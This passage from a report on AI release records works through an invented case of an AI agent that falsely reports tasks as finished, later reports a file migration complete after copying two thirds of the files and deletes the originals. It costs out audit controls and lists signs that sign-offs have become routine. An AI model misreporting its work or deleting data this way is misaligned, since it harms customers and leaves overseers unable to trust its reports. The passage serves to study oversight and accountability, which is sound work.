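Candidate B has the same weights as A but a new rule about sending files. The rule affects only the 18 evaluations in which the agent uses tools, so the laboratory runs those on B and keeps A's results for the other 22. It had already run 35 evaluations on A, and the re-run brings the total to 54.

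The third failure leads to the override. In the objection, Lindqvist points out that none of the 300 tasks in evaluation 31 lasted more than an hour, but that customers will leave the agent working overnight, when nobody is there to notice a false report. Strand replies that the deployment system will stop any task once the customer has been away for 30 minutes. The limit will stay until the agent passes a second test on 300 new tasks, due by day 60. If the agent fails, Strand will withdraw it.

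### What the record would cost

The table estimates the staff hours for this release in two versions, using assumed rather than measured hours. The full copy treats every evaluation as a drug company might treat a critical test and repeats all 40 on candidate B, for a total of 76 runs. The reduced version concentrates on the 12 evaluations that matter most.

| Task | Full copy | Hours | Reduced version | Hours |
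|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the evaluations | 40 scripts, 12 hours each to write and 4 to review | 640 | 6 hours for each of the 12, half an hour for each of the other 28 | 86 |
| Check the testing software | Full validation | 200 | Tests of the parts that changed | 20 |
| Document and check the runs | 4 hours for each of 76 runs | 304 | Automatic records, and 3 hours reading raw answers for each of the 12 | 36 |
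| Review the audit trail | Every entry | 24 | A search for suspicious patterns | 8 |
| Investigate three failures | 40 hours each, with a report on corrective action | 120 | 10 hours each | 30 |
| Read the file and sign | 8 hours for each of five signatures | 40 | The same | 40 |
| Write and answer the objection | 10 hours | 10 | The same | 10 |
| Assemble and archive the file | Manual indexing and checking | 40 | Mostly automatic | 6 |
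| **Total** | | **1,378** | | **236** |

The reduced version takes about a sixth of the time of the full copy, but it does not cut the time spent by the signers or the objector. Their share of the total therefore rises from less than 4 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

Writing the entries takes little of the time in the table, and most of the hours go on planning, checking and investigating. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Reviews Rules for Safe Drug Production Practices*, the FDA estimates that makers of finished drugs spend an average of 0.64 hours (about 38 minutes) on each GMP record. At that rate, 100 entries written by hand would take 64 hours.

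The totals leave out running the evaluations, repairing the model and building the logging system. If the system took 3,000 hours to build and the laboratory made 12 releases in the first year, building it would add 250 hours to each release, which would more than double the time needed for the reduced version.

Laboratories now release models quickly. Google DeepMind launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That is an average of one about every 12 days, which is how long the whole process takes in our invented example.

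A person who works 40 hours a week works 280 hours in seven weeks. Four full records would take 5,512 hours, or about 20 people working full time. Four reduced records would take 944 hours, or between three and four people. If every figure for the reduced record doubled, seven people would be enough. A company of Google's size could staff any of these.

Delay is a bigger problem than wages. In the full copy, staff would have to finish the scripts before testing started. That would take eight people two working weeks, so the company would be writing scripts for one model while still testing the previous one. If it could reuse 30 scripts after reviewing each for two hours, planning would drop from 640 hours to 220. In the reduced version, four people could finish planning in about three days.

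Successive models can be similar enough for such reuse. Artificial Analysis scored Neon only one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on its index of model ability. A laboratory in that position could start from the old test plan and objections, but it would still need new results, because two models with similar overall scores can have different faults.

The chief executive's time is harder to increase. Eight hours on each of four releases comes to 32 hours every seven weeks, which is most of a working week. An executive who cannot spare that time will sign without reading much of the file, and hiring more people to prepare it will not help.

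### Six months later

On day 60 of the invented example, the agent falsely reports 13 of 300 new tasks as finished, which is within the limit. Two days later, Strand and Okafor sign an entry that removes the 30-minute limit. Six months after the launch, an accounting firm leaves the agent to move its clients' files to a new server overnight. The agent copies only two thirds of the files, reports that it has copied them all, and deletes the originals.

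With the complete record, an investigator could work out in an afternoon most of what happened. The laboratory knew that the agent sometimes made false reports. Lindqvist had warned about overnight work, and Strand had responded with a sensible restriction. But the second test again used only tasks of less than an hour, so it gave no evidence about the danger Lindqvist had raised, and Strand and Okafor removed the restriction anyway. The investigator would still have to ask whether they had noticed this gap in the test.

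The table removes one control at a time and leaves the others in place.

| Control removed | What the investigator could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Hash of the candidate | Whether the laboratory had tested the version it sold, or a different one with the same name |
| Limits set before testing | Whether 21 false reports in 300 counted as a failure at the time |
| Automatic list of runs | Whether the pass on day 60 was the first attempt or the best of several |
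| Hashes held by an outsider | Whether someone wrote Strand's answer to the objection after the accident |
| Signatures with a stated meaning | Whether Okafor approved the release or only confirmed that testing had finished |
| Evaluators separate from builders | Whether the people who wanted the launch had chosen easy tasks for the second test |
| Objection and override entries | Whether anyone had foreseen the danger, and whether Strand knew of it before the launch |
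| Change control | Who removed the 30-minute limit, when, and on what evidence |
| Archived weights | Whether the agent makes more false reports in overnight tasks than in short ones |

Some of these gaps would do more harm than others. Without a record of the objection and the override, the accident would look like bad luck, and the investigator might never learn that there had been a warning. If only the stated meaning of Okafor's signature were missing, the investigator could ask Okafor and look for emails, though memories can differ, as they did over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

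Merging the evaluators with the builders would be the hardest change to detect, because every entry could look the same as before. The investigator would need to know who employed the testers and who set their pay.

Even the complete release record does not prove which version was running at the accounting firm that night. Using an invented case of a bank's mortgage chatbot, Ojewale and colleagues list what investigators would need months after a bad answer: the model version serving customers at the time, the prompts and settings in use, and any emergency fixes, along with who authorised them. The laboratory should therefore keep its deployment logs for as long as it keeps the release record. If it deleted them after 90 days, they would have been gone for three months by the time the investigator in this example needed them.

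### Signs that the record has become a formality

An organisation can keep filling in a record like this long after people have stopped using it to make decisions. An inspector who reads several releases together might notice some of these signs:

- **Approvals follow within minutes.** A signer approves a 200-page report six minutes after it arrives, without having opened any earlier drafts.
- **Signatures arrive in a burst.** All the final approvals come within five minutes of the first, which suggests that the later signers relied on the first one.
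- **The reasons have identical wording.** The standard statement above a signature should be the same each time, but the explanation of why a particular risk is acceptable should not be. A copied explanation may also refer to a safeguard that the new model lacks.
- **Failures always have the same cause.** If every failed evaluation turns out to be a grading error and none is a fault in the model, staff may be looking for reasons to run the test again.
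- **The limits follow the scores.** Each new limit is slightly looser than the last, and the new model just meets it.
- **Nobody ever refuses a release.**

The last sign is weak evidence on its own. If an approver refuses each candidate independently with probability *r*, the chance of 40 approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰.

| True refusal rate | Chance of 40 approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
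| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if the observed result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring under it. By that standard, 40 approvals in a row are compatible with any true refusal rate from zero to about 7 per cent. An approver who would stop one candidate in 15 could therefore have the same record as one who would never stop any. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 approvals in a row, or 25 years for a laboratory that made 12 releases a year.

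An inspector would learn more from the number of changed decisions, the figure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer. In the invented example, nobody refused the release, but candidate A never reached a customer, and candidate B went on sale with a time limit it would not otherwise have had.
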